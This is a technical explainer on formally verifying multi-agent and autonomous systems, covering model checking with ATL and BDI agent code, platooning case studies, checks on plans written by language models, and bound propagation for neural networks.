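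In 2005, Raimondi and Lomuscio needed 1.2 seconds for three cryptographers, 649 seconds for seven and 9,644 seconds for eight. They attribute the last jump to the software's failure to find a compact order for the decision diagram in reasonable time. Ten years later, Lomuscio and colleagues compared an improved MCMAS with two other checkers for knowledge, MCK and MCTK, on a privacy formula:

| Cryptographers | MCMAS | MCTK | MCK |
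|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 s | 0.13 s | 75 s |
| 20 | 0.67 s | 35 s | 13 hours |
| 30 | 1.5 s | 2.9 s | over 24 hours |
| 50 | 13 s | 72 s | over 24 hours |
| 60 | 14 s | over 24 hours | over 24 hours |

On a simpler formula without knowledge, MCMAS got as far as 250 cryptographers in 51 minutes.

MCMAS can't necessarily handle sixty agents of other kinds, because the cryptographers all follow the same short protocol, which suits decision diagrams. In another puzzle, prisoners have to work out from a single light bulb whether all of them have visited a room. With 25 prisoners, the diagram had 196 yes-or-no variables and the check took about two hours, whereas 50 cryptographers needed 453 variables but only 13 seconds. The number of agents or variables is therefore a poor guide to how long a check will take. On less regular problems, such as contracts between companies that buy and install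 software, the researchers report no difficulty with up to about 10¹² states.

Raimondi and Lomuscio also checked a version in which the first cryptographer may say the opposite of what the protocol requires. The others then no longer know from an odd count that a colleague paid. They know it only on the assumption that everyone else followed the protocol, just as A's knowledge about B depended on B's rule.

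### Any number of agents

Checking a model with sixty cryptographers proves nothing about a model with sixty-one. A designer of robot swarms may want a proof that covers every swarm size, but *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) points out that there are infinitely many networks to analyse. No algorithm can solve this problem in general.

Some systems have a cutoff, a number of agents such that checking every size up to it also settles all larger sizes. Suppose any number of carts share the corridor, and each may go or wait whenever the corridor is empty. If a collision occurs with a hundred carts, two of them must have entered together. Those two could do the same without the other 98, because the corridor would still be empty when they entered. So if two carts can't collide, no larger number can, and the cutoff is two.

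Kouvaros's *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* reports that a cutoff always exists, and an algorithm can compute it, if all agents are copies of one template and act in lockstep. If they act at different times, whether a cutoff exists depends on how they communicate. Kouvaros says that systems without a cutoff often have impractical cycles, which can repeat only a certain number of times that depends on the exact number of agents. The first swarm algorithms that researchers verified for any number of robots were one for gathering in one place and one for foraging. They used an extension called MCMAS-P, which Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* still labels experimental. Related methods calculate the largest proportion of faulty robots that a swarm can tolerate.

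Without a cutoff, checking particular sizes gives only evidence that a result holds for every size. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a 2005 conjecture by McIver and Morgan about which starting arrangements make a certain ring of computers slowest to recover from errors. Probabilistic model checking supported the conjecture, but a proof took more than ten years.

### When the formal model leaves something out

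The rule that passed the safety check above still allows the trace WW, CW, DC, DD, and so the head-on crash in the doorway. The checker can't find this crash until the formal model includes the doorway. A fourth position, E, can represent the step in which a cart leaves the corridor through the far door, and a state then counts as a collision if each cart is in either C or E. With these changes, the same search returns the counterexample WW, CW, EC. If B has to wait until A is done, the carts can reach only seven states (WW, CW, EW, DW, DC, DE and DD), and none is a collision. This proof covers the doorway, but not obstacles missing from the model, such as a pallet left in the corridor.

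The Remote Agent was NASA software that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for a short experiment in 1999. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* how they checked part of it two years before the flight. They spent about twelve person-weeks turning some 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line formal model. The searches took between half a second and 20 seconds and found five errors. In one, a background task checked for new events, found none and went to sleep. If an event arrived between the check and the sleep, the task missed it.

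In flight, the Remote Agent got stuck within a day. The cause was the same kind of error, in a part of the code that the earlier check hadn't covered. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had also missed it, because it required very unlikely timing. The mission team decided not to send a patch, because they hadn't tested the patch enough and thought the problem was very unlikely to recur.

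Even for the part they checked, Havelund and colleagues simplified the code mostly by judgement, without proving that the simplified version kept all the original's errors. They acknowledge that they may have removed some. The errors they found were easier to confirm, and all five were in the original code.

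## Checking what agents can bring about together or against each other

The searches so far treat cart B's choices as things that happen. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, assigns each choice to the agent that makes it. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that A, either one agent or a group, has a strategy that guarantees φ whatever the others do. A strategy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it can distinguish.

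### What a cart can guarantee

Suppose for now that both carts can see the whole state. In the original nine-state system, these are the results when both carts are waiting (WW):

| Formula | Meaning | Holds at WW? |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬(inA ∧ inB) | A can rule out a collision | Yes, by never going |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F doneA | A can make sure that it finishes | No |
| ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ G ¬doneA | B can make sure that A never finishes | No |
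| ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ F (doneA ∧ doneB) | Together they can make sure that both finish | Yes, in three steps |

In the last row, A goes first and B goes as A leaves, which gives WW, CW, DC, DD.

A checker gets these answers with the same backward search as before, but with a different rule for marking states. For the second row, it marks a state only if A has a choice after which every reply by B leads to a marked state. It starts with the states in which A is done: DW, DC and DD. The first round adds CW and CD, and the second adds WC and WD. WW is never marked, because B may make the same choice as A, whether that is to go or to wait. So A can guarantee that it finishes from seven of the nine states, but not from the starting state.

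B can't stop A either. If B waits, A may go, and if B goes, A may wait and then follow. Because the carts choose at the same time, the fact that one cart can't guarantee an outcome doesn't mean the other can prevent it.

In ATL, every temporal operator needs its own ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩, so each goal gets its own strategy. This can be misleading, because a formula can be true even if no single strategy achieves all its goals. Kurpiewski (2025), in *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams*, describes a coercer who threatens to punish a voter for not voting as instructed. If there are no receipts, the coercer can't find out how anyone voted. He can punish everybody, which guarantees that every disobedient voter suffers, or punish nobody, which guarantees that no obedient voter does. He can't guarantee both, so his threat is empty. A larger logic, ATL\*, can put both goals under one ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩, so a single strategy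 has to achieve them. Strategy logic goes further by naming strategies, so a formula can compare two of them.

### What the carts can see and remember

If each cart sees only its own position, its strategy has to be uniform, meaning it prescribes the same action in any two situations the cart can't distinguish. The plan above breaks this rule because B waits in WW and goes in CW, although its own position is W in both.

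If the carts also have no memory, each has only two strategies, "go when waiting" and "wait when waiting". That leaves four combinations:

- Both go, and they collide.
- A goes and B waits forever.
- B goes and A waits forever.
- Both wait forever.

None gets both carts through, so ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩ F (doneA ∧ doneB) is now false. Choosing moves at random helps in practice. If A goes at once and B goes with probability 1/1,000 at each step, both finish with probability 99.9%, though B waits about 1,000 steps on average. But ATL requires success on every path, so the formula remains false.

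If each cart can count steps, the guarantee holds again. A goes on the first step and B on the second. B still can't see A, but it can tell its first step from its second, and under the agreed plan A is in the corridor by the second step. The guarantee depends on the clocks, because if A's clock is one step late, both carts go together and collide. In the version with the doorway, B would have to count one more step.

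A strategy can also succeed by luck, as when A goes in WD without knowing that B has finished. Kurpiewski rules this out by requiring a strategy to work from every state the agents consider possible. This seems right for a safety check, because otherwise a lucky guess would count as an ability.

### From polynomial time to undecidable

The difficulty of checking depends heavily on the logic and on what the agents know:

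| What the checker has to settle | Worst case |
|---|---|
| ATL, agents see everything | Polynomial time |
| ATL, partial view, no memory | Polynomial time plus repeated calls to a solver for NP problems |
| ATL\*, agents see everything | Doubly exponential time |
| Strategy logic, agents see everything | Worse than any fixed tower of exponentials |
| ATL, partial view, perfect memory | Undecidable |

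For the first row, the time is proportional to the number of moves in the formal model multiplied by the length of the formula. "Doubly exponential" means growth like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is 256 for n = 3 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5.

For years, researchers cited the result in the last row based on unpublished work. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved it formally in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. For any Turing machine, a simple mathematical computer with an endless tape, they construct a game with three agents and finitely many states, in which agents 1 and 2 have to keep the game "ok" forever. Agent 3's choices determine which part of the tape the other two must account for. Agent 1 can't distinguish a tape cell from the gap to its right, and agent 2 can't distinguish that gap from the next cell. Each has to act the same way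 in the two places it can't tell apart, which passes information along the tape. The two agents can keep the game "ok" only by simulating the machine correctly, and they can do so forever exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that could decide whether ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ G ok holds in every such game could therefore decide whether any Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

The proof requires only two cooperating agents with different partial views, one opponent and a plain safety property. Language-model agents often meet these conditions. Each keeps a transcript of its own work, which serves as memory, and reads other agents' messages but not their reasoning. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, point out that A2A, Google's protocol for delegation and negotiation between agents, is designed so that agents never see each other's internal state.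 Two agents that have read different documents and must act consistently are in much the same position as agents 1 and 2.

Undecidability only rules out an algorithm that works for every system, and the carts were easy to check by hand. Real agents also have finite memory, so a checker could in principle try every strategy. However, an agent that receives one yes-or-no observation per step has 32 possible histories after five steps. With two actions available, there are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) ways to assign an action to each history at that step alone.

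Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing what each agent sees. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, proved that checking becomes decidable when observations are hierarchical, meaning that the agents can be ordered so that each sees everything the next one sees. Observations are hierarchical when a supervisor reads its only helper's full transcript, but not when two helpers each have a private transcript.

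### A checker for ATL\*

*ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents the first tool made specifically for ATL\*. Like an LTL checker, the tool combines an automaton for the formula with the formal model, but it then solves the resulting game between the group and the other agents. Like MCMAS, it stores sets of states as decision diagrams.

In the largest test, the tool handled over 3 million states in under 1.5 hours. An otherwise similar version that lists states one by one took more than 27 hours for nearly 500,000. The test used finite traces, an artificial system built around a counter, and a short formula that is true if the group can bring the counter to its maximum. Longer formulas were a bigger obstacle than more states. On a model with about 1,000 states, the time began to grow exponentially once the formula had twelve nested goals. With nineteen nested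 goals, none of the three programs that build the automaton could finish.

For infinite traces, the researchers compared ATL\*AS with an earlier version of MCMAS for a fragment of strategy logic. In the test, several processes compete for a shared resource, and each should be able to ensure that it never waits forever. With six processes, ATL\*AS took 21 seconds and the older tool took 60,851 seconds (almost 17 hours). The speedup is large, but the system had only 257 states.

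They also modelled a cyberattack on five servers. Two defenders share a budget, and every defensive action costs something. The tool searched for the smallest budget with which the defenders could guarantee that the attacker had lost control after ten steps. The answer depended on how the defenders turned warning signs into a level of suspicion:

| Rule for raising suspicion | Smallest sufficient budget |
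|---|---|
| Proportional to the risk | 10 |
| Aggressive | 12 |
| Conservative | 14 |
| By variety of warning signs | 14 |

Real defenders can't see everything the attacker does, but modelling this leads to the undecidable case. The researchers therefore kept perfect information and restricted the defenders' actions instead. A defender can take a countermeasure on a server only if the suspicion level allows it, and must monitor the server to update that level. But its strategy may still depend on the full state, so it can choose to monitor the server that the attacker is on. The budgets are best read as minimums. If a budget of 9 isn't enough for defenders who see everything, it isn't enough for real defenders, who may need more than 10.

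The formula ⟨⟨D₁,D₂⟩⟩ F G ¬compromised_1 is also too weak for a scenario about confidentiality, because on a finite trace F G, like G F, concerns only the last state. An attacker can copy the data in step 3 and lose access in step 9 without violating the formula. G ¬compromised_1 would be closer to what the defenders need.

### Approximating the answer

When an exact check is too hard, a checker can look for an upper and a lower bound on what a group of agents can do. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) proposed this for agents with a partial view. For the upper bound, the checker assumes the agents see everything. If they can't guarantee the goal even then, they can't with a partial view either.

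The lower bound is harder to construct. An agent must choose the same action in every state that looks the same to it, so steps that work separately may not combine into one strategy. Kurpiewski shows that the obvious translation of the perfect-information method can both report abilities the agents lack and miss abilities they have. The corrected version counts a step only if the group can make it from every state in a wider set, which includes the states the agents consider possible, the states they think their partners might consider possible, and so on. If a goal passes this stricter test, the agents can guarantee it.

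If the goal passes the easy test and fails the strict one, the result is inconclusive. This happens with the two carts that see only themselves and have no memory. They could both get through if they saw everything, so the upper bound is "yes". The lower bound has to be "no" because the true answer is "no". Trying the four combinations still settles the question.

Kurpiewski's results vary just as much from one kind of system to another. In formal models of the last tricks of a bridge game, the two bounds agreed in every deal tested. The largest, a single hand-picked deal, had 70 million states and took about 75 minutes. MCMAS took 2.4 hours on a deal with about 350 states and exceeded the 48-hour limit on larger ones. When the declarer was absent-minded, the bounds agreed in only 80% of three-card deals. For drones with imprecise location sensors, they never agreed.

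Two other methods worked better on the drones. A direct search for uniform strategies found a winning one in 90% of runs on a small map, but ran out of time on a larger one. The other method starts with a strategy for drones that see everything, then tries to remove cases where the strategy prescribes different actions in states the drones can't tell apart. It produced a uniform strategy in 60% of runs on both maps. Neither method proves anything when it finds no strategy.

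### Letting a language model propose the strategy

Finding a strategy is often much harder than checking one, so a language model can do the searching as long as a checker verifies the result. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) combines the language model Qwen3-32B with VITAMIN, an open-source checker for multi-agent systems, to find "natural" strategies. These are short lists of if-then rules with a limit on total length. For cart B, one would be "If A is done, go; otherwise wait". Qwen proposes a list, and VITAMIN either certifies it or returns a diagnosis that Qwen can use for another attempt.

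The system gave the right result in 92% of 1,411 test cases. In 41 cases the proposed strategy failed the check, and in 72 Qwen found no strategy although one might exist. The researchers left out another 51 cases in which Qwen's output hit the length limit, and counting those as failures lowers the figure to about 89%. None of these errors leads to a false guarantee, because the system accepts a strategy only if VITAMIN certifies it.

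It is harder to show that no short strategy exists. If Qwen finds nothing, VITAMIN checks whether any strategy would work under ordinary ATL, with no limit on length. If none would, no short one exists either. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. An older tool that tries every short strategy timed out at 14 states, while the new system handled 50 states in about 200 seconds. But when the older tool finishes, it can prove that no short strategy exists, and it was much faster on the smallest systems (0.8 seconds against about 70).

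### What happens in equilibrium

ATL guarantees allow for the worst that other agents could do. This is often too pessimistic, since another company's cart normally has to get through the corridor as well. Rational verification checks what will happen if every agent sensibly pursues its own goal. The usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

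Suppose each cart's goal is to finish, and both see the whole state. "A first, then B" and "B first, then A" are both equilibria because both carts reach their goals. A collision can't happen in equilibrium, since A would have done better to wait a step and follow B. An equilibrium also can't have both carts waiting forever, since either could go. So both carts finish in every equilibrium, although neither can guarantee this by itself.

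But there is more than one equilibrium, and the carts may not agree on which to follow. If A plays its part in "A first" and B plays its part in "B first", both go at once and collide. Two identical carts that don't use random choices always do the same thing at the same time, so they can't reach either equilibrium.

A claim about every equilibrium can also be vacuously true because no equilibrium exists. Suppose B's goal is to stop A from finishing. Whatever fixed strategies the carts follow, one of them could do better by changing, so there is no equilibrium without random choices. Both "the carts collide in every equilibrium" and "the carts never collide in any equilibrium" are then true.

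*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes EVE, a tool that performs these checks. The user writes each agent's goal and a claim about the whole system in LTL, and EVE checks whether the claim holds in some equilibrium or in all of them. It can also check whether an equilibrium exists, which is worth doing first. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues note in *On computational tractability for rational verification* that the problem takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. It becomes easier if each agent instead tries to maximise its average reward over time. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) proves that, for such agents, checking whether some equilibrium satisfies an LTL formula is no harder, in complexity terms, than ordinary LTL model checking.

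### Do language-model agents pursue their stated goals?

All of this assumes that each agent pursues the goal the user wrote for it. For a language-model agent, that goal is usually a sentence in a prompt, and training may have given the agent other tendencies.

Albayaydh and Zhao tested two small, older Llama models in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best policy in such an auction is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever the others do. In one example, the item was worth 40, 65 and 90 to the three bidders. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 runs. Llama 3.1 8B bid its true value in only one of 30 runs, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. With both models, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most.

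Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the auction's theoretical guarantee of honest bidding depends on which language model runs the agent. That seems right, but the result is weaker evidence against rational verification than it looks. If nobody else bids more than 65, every bid above 65 wins at the same price, so a bid of 75 can still be part of a Nash equilibrium. Inexact bids would matter if a rival bid closer to the item's value of 90. If the rival bids 80, a bid of 75 loses an item that would have cost 80. If the rival bids 95, a bid of 100 wins the item at a loss of 5.

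They also had pairs of agents divide two goods, with 100 units of each. Each agent knew its own preferences and valued one good twice as highly as the other, but the two agents had different favourites. Giving each agent all of its favourite good was worth 200 to each, while an even split was worth 150 to each. In free-form negotiations that ended in a deal, the agents averaged about 75% of the maximum combined value, the same as an even split. Fixed message types for offers and acceptances raised this to 84% for Llama 4 Scout but made almost no difference for the smaller model.

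The study is small, and the paper still contains drafting notes, so it is no guide to how today's frontier models negotiate. Albayaydh and Zhao also cite 2024 work by Davidson and colleagues, who found that language models often accepted dominated offers, which were worse for them than an available alternative. This finding contradicts the assumption more directly, but the models are now two years old.

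One explanation Albayaydh and Zhao suggest is that training makes language models agreeable, so they concede too early. Even a mild tendency to concede can reverse an equilibrium result. If each cart's real goal is to stay out of the corridor until the other has finished, each can achieve it by waiting. Both therefore achieve it in every equilibrium, so neither ever enters. An equilibrium check based on the stated goals would still report that both carts always get through.

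## Verifying the program that makes the decisions

The checks described so far work on a hand-written formal model of the agent. That model can leave out errors that exist in the real program, as the researchers who checked NASA's Remote Agent acknowledged. If the agent's program is small and explicit enough, a checker can run the program itself. BDI agents suit this approach because their programs consist of beliefs, goals and plans that a checker can inspect.

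### The BDI cycle

A BDI agent repeatedly takes in percepts (sensor reports and messages), updates its beliefs, selects a plan that fits its goals and beliefs, and acts. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, divide the middle of this cycle into resolving conflicts among beliefs, generating options, and filtering those options down to the ones the agent commits to, which are its intentions. In most BDI systems a programmer writes the plans in advance, and the agent only chooses among them.

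A plan has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a list of things to do. Cart B could have two:

- When you want to get through the corridor and don't believe that A is done, wait for news of A.
- When you want to get through the corridor and believe that A is done, go.

B keeps trying these plans until it believes that it is through.

The BDI agent makes the decisions a human driver would make, such as when to go, while conventional controllers handle speed and steering. A layer between the agent and the controllers turns streams of sensor readings into beliefs, so that a distance of 4 cm becomes "too close". An older approach puts the decisions and the equations of motion into one formal model, called a hybrid automaton. According to *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018), this scales badly as the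 decisions get more complex. Separating the decisions from the equations leaves the agent with a handful of yes-or-no beliefs, which a checker can search.

### Running the real code on every input

MCAPL is a framework that runs BDI programming languages, including Gwendolen, in Java. Its checker, AJPF, extends Java PathFinder, which can return to an earlier point in a program's run and try a different branch. AJPF therefore executes the agent's actual code. Each time percepts can arrive, it tries every combination of them and checks the property on every resulting run.

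In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives the example of an agent with two plans: "if you believe there is an obstacle, stop" and "if you believe there is a path, follow it". The property to verify is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. There are four combinations of percepts to check. If the programmer gave the second plan priority, the property fails only when the sensors report both an obstacle and a path. Dennis says AJPF typically finds errors of this kind, where the programmer didn't think about two things happening at once.

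The number of cases grows quickly because new percepts can arrive after every action. Dennis also describes a cruise control with four percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. These can combine in 16 ways after each action. One check took 32 minutes and covered 4,906 states. This fell to 8 minutes and 1,677 states under the assumption that the driver never presses both pedals and accelerates only when it is safe.

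A proof that relies on assumptions about the driver's behaviour covers only drivers who meet them. To show the danger, the researchers removed a rule that let the software override unsafe acceleration. The program still passed the check with the assumptions but failed without them. In a motorway simulation, a runtime monitor detected when the driver broke the assumptions.

### A proof about beliefs

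AJPF's specification language adds operators for beliefs, goals, intentions and actions to LTL. The operator Bel means "the agent believes", so the no-collision requirement changes from G ¬collision to G Bel ¬collision. Dennis and colleagues argue that the second version is the right one to prove, because nobody can give a checker a complete description of the real world. The proof shows that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes is unsafe.

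Belief is weaker than the knowledge operator K, under which an agent can know only what is true. Bel p means only that p follows from what the agent has stored. If a dirty sensor makes B believe that A is done, B can drive into A without violating the property that AJPF proved.

A robot for inspecting nuclear sites shows how wide this gap can be. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, gave it a separate Gwendolen agent with a single plan: if an obstacle is within 5 cm, send a stop command and record that the robot has stopped. With AJPF they verified:

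G (Bel too_close → F Bel stopped)

The agent itself adds the belief "stopped" right after sending the command, so this formula would hold even if the brakes were disconnected. The formula also sets no deadline, because AJPF can't handle explicit timing. The test environment printed in the article generates "stopped" at random but never "too close". If the full code does the same, the formula holds vacuously. The lab tests are better evidence about the brakes, because the robot stopped every time an obstacle came too close, including when the researchers moved obstacles during the run.

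### Vehicles joining a platoon

The most detailed study of this kind concerns platoons, in which a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) programmed the followers' decision-making in Gwendolen. To join in the middle, a vehicle asks the leader, who tells another vehicle to open a gap of about 17 metres. Once the leader agrees, the human driver in the joining vehicle changes lane. That vehicle's agent then switches on automatic speed control and, once within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead, automatic steering. Finally, the leader has the gap closed to about 5 metres.

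The researchers divided the requirements between two checkers:

| Requirement | Checker |
|---|---|
| No lane change to join without believing that the leader has agreed | AJPF |
| No automatic speed control without believing that the vehicle has changed lane | AJPF |
| No automatic steering without believing that the vehicle ahead is close enough | AJPF |
| No return to manual speed control without believing that the leader has agreed to let the vehicle leave | AJPF |
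| If the leader agrees to a request, the lane change eventually starts | AJPF |
| When a vehicle receives agreement to join, the gap is already open | Uppaal |
| A completed join takes 50–90 seconds, and a completed departure 30–50 | Uppaal |

Under the formula for the first requirement, a vehicle that never believes it has agreement must never start to change lane. Checking the formula also catches code that lets a vehicle change lane before it has agreement, even though a run in which agreement arrives later satisfies the formula. The agent can't foresee messages, so if its code ever allowed an early lane change, AJPF would also explore the run in which agreement never arrives, and that run would violate the formula.

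AJPF has no clocks, so it couldn't check the last requirement. It was also too slow to check a whole platoon, since a single agent took around 12 hours. The researchers therefore used Uppaal, which checks timed automata, or formal models with clocks. They built these by hand for a leader and three other vehicles, keeping each agent's messages and commands but leaving out its reasoning. Uppaal checked these simplified models in less than three seconds.

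To combine the results, they proved a theorem. For two vehicles, it requires three checks:

1. The first vehicle's real agent code meets the belief requirements when simplified, untimed versions replace the vehicle and the communications.
2. The second vehicle's code does too.
3. The whole system meets the timing requirements when simplified agents replace the real code.

The full system then meets both sets of requirements. The untimed versions allow everything the real parts can do and more, so any violation by the real parts would also appear in the untimed versions. Each belief requirement concerns only one agent, and the agents' code contains no delays of its own. The theorem doesn't cover requirements that mix time and belief, such as "within five seconds, the vehicle believes that it has changed lane".

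The third check depends on how accurately the hand-built automata represent the agent. The researchers tested this by writing formulas that describe the automata's behaviour, without the timing, and verifying them on the agent code. But the timings seem inconsistent. In the article, adjusting a gap takes 10 ± 5 seconds, changing lane 20 ± 5, and closing up on the vehicle ahead 10 ± 5. A join includes two gap adjustments and one each of the others, so it should take 30–70 seconds, not the verified 50–90. A departure should take 20–40 seconds, not the verified 30–50. The verified ranges fit if each step takes between its nominal time and ten seconds longer, so the automata may contain different delays from the ones in the text.

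AJPF also limited what the agent could do. Kamali and colleagues left out two procedures for communication delays, one for keeping the platoon safe and one for dissolving it, because AJPF couldn't verify any property with them included. A proof would be particularly useful when communication is delayed.

Kamali, Linker and Fisher automated the lane change in a follow-up paper, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018). A vehicle first claims a space in the next lane, much like signalling, and moves only if no other vehicle has claimed or occupied it. Checks in Uppaal showed that vehicles could still join and leave within the same time limits. An earlier computer-checked proof showed that two vehicles never occupy the same space. That proof assumes that all vehicles keep their distance and follow the claiming rule, so it does not cover a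 human driver who cuts in.

The researchers didn't rerun AJPF, reasoning that only other parts of the system had changed. But they also mention "minor changes" to the agent program, and strictly speaking the old proof doesn't cover a changed program.

### Choosing what to hit

The same tools can check how an agent chooses between bad outcomes. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) programmed a taxi that moves around a grid. When the taxi can't avoid a crash, it has to hit a low-damage obstacle if there is one, and otherwise a moderate-damage one. AJPF verified this for one layout with three obstacles, searching 25,465 states.

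The ranking counts only damage to the taxi, so a pedestrian could rank as the best thing to hit, and AJPF could still verify that the taxi always makes that choice. The proof shows that the agent follows its ranking, but someone still has to decide whether the ranking is acceptable.

### Limits in practice

None of these systems was in routine service. The platooning code ran in a driving simulator and on small outdoor rovers, the inspection robot ran in a simulator and a lab, and the taxi ran on its grid. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that Gwendolen has relatively few users. Researchers still recommend the approach for dangerous places. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) proposes a BDI agent for high-level decisions because AJPF can check the code that will actually run. It also suggests translating the verified formulas into ordinary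 language so people without training in logic can compare them with the requirements.

Another obstacle is that programmers normally write the plans by hand, which may not be feasible when there are many possible situations. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) describes a tool that generates plans from a goal written in ATL. Many researchers now use language models instead.

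### Adding a language model

Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers that put machine learning into BDI agents or agents with a similar structure. Half used language models. Most of the work concerned beliefs or planning, including 51 papers in which machine learning generated plans. Only three dealt with filtering intentions, and none with generating options. Few of the systems using language models wrote plans in a rigorous symbolic form, and Agiollo and Omicini describe the verification of plans as underdeveloped.

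How much of an AJPF proof still holds depends on what the language model does. If the model reads the leader's messages and sets the belief "the leader has agreed" to true or false, the proof still holds, because AJPF has already tried both values at every point. The vehicle still never changes lane without believing that the leader has agreed, but that belief may now be wrong because the language model misread "not yet". Proofs that rely on assumptions about percepts are easier to invalidate, because the language model's output can break those assumptions. For example, if it describes the driver as both braking and accelerating, the cruise control faces a case that AJPF did not check.

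Verification can prove even less if the beliefs themselves are free text. In NatBDI, a system that Bădică and colleagues describe, developers write the plans in restricted English, and a language-inference model determines whether the agent's beliefs satisfy a plan's condition. A checker then has no finite list of beliefs to try. It could instead try each condition as both true and false, which for Dennis's two plans gives four cases again. This would prove that the agent stops whenever the model classifies a belief as describing an obstacle, but not that the model would classify "a pallet is lying across the lane" that way.

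If a language model writes plans before the agent is deployed, AJPF can check them like any other code. But if the model adds plans during operation, the running program is no longer the one AJPF checked, and another 12-hour check is rarely an option. Someone then has to check each new plan separately, which is easier if the plan is a short list of steps.

*As You Wish* (2026) checks mission plans for farm robots. One language model turns the user's request into a plan, and a second writes an LTL formula from the same request without seeing the plan. The model checker SPIN then checks the plan against the formula. Because the models work separately, the same mistake is less likely to appear in both the plan and the formula, though an ambiguous request could still mislead both models in the same way. The system accepts only formulas that a finite run can satisfy, such as "visit every row,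 then return", so a permanent ban has to be rewritten as something like "stay away from the shed until the mission is over".

Plans from language models need checking. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave four language models planning tasks in English and checked every action against a formal model hidden from them. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to submit a complete plan, but at most 40% when it acted step by step. The tasks weren't harder step by step, because an agent could have made a complete plan first and then followed it. The agents mostly acted without looking at the current state, which amounts to skipping the first part of the BDI cycle. They recognised impossible tasks in under 10% of attempts. The language models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which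 is now old, so newer ones may do considerably better.

Long plans also remain a problem for the checkers. None of the studies that Dantas and colleagues surveyed model-checked plans on the scale of realistic software tasks, which can involve hundreds of actions. For a robot with a few clear safety rules, it may be easier to let the language model plan freely and give a small verified agent the power to stop it, as on the inspection robot. The proof about the small agent then doesn't depend on how the language model plans.

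## Verifying a neural network inside an agent

AJPF can check a BDI agent because it can run the agent's plans one branch at a time. A learned policy has no plans, only a long calculation that turns numbers into other numbers. Verifying it means checking whether the output stays in an allowed set for every input in a given region. For a network that advises pilots, the region could be every combination of speeds and distances in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The allowed set would be every output except "clear of conflict". The region contains infinitely many inputs, so a checker has to deal with them together.

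### One decision

Most of the networks that checkers handle well use ReLU, a function that returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1

Suppose y is a steering command that has to stay between −0.1 and 0.6. The simplest check uses interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through the calculation. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a range of −0.5 to 1, which extends past both limits.

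This is a false alarm, because the true range is 0 to 0.5. Interval arithmetic combines the first neuron's highest output, which occurs only at x = 1, with the second neuron's lowest, which occurs only when x is at most 0.5.

Linear bounds avoid some of this by keeping x in the formulas, with one straight line above each neuron's output and one below it. The first neuron's output is at most x and at least (2x − 1)/4, and the second's is at most x/2 and at least x − 0.5. So y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 and at least (2x − 1)/4 − x/2 = −0.25. The upper limit is now exact, but the lower one still falls outside the requirement. Other lower lines are also valid, and good tools search for the slopes that give the tightest result.

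Both methods are forms of bound propagation, which computes bounds layer by layer and is sound but incomplete. To remove the last false alarm, a checker can split the problem at x = 0.5. Below that point, both neurons output 0, so y = 0. Above it, both pass their input through, so y = (2x − 1) − (x − 0.5) = x − 0.5, which runs from 0 to 0.5.

| Method | Range it proves for y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 to 1 |
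| Linear bounds | −0.25 to 0.5 |
| Linear bounds, split at x = 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

The split is enough only because of the linear formulas. Plain intervals again give a range of −0.5 to 1 on the upper half, which would have to be cut into five equal pieces to prove the requirement. Checking five pieces takes little computation, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, and even a small colour picture has 3,072 inputs.

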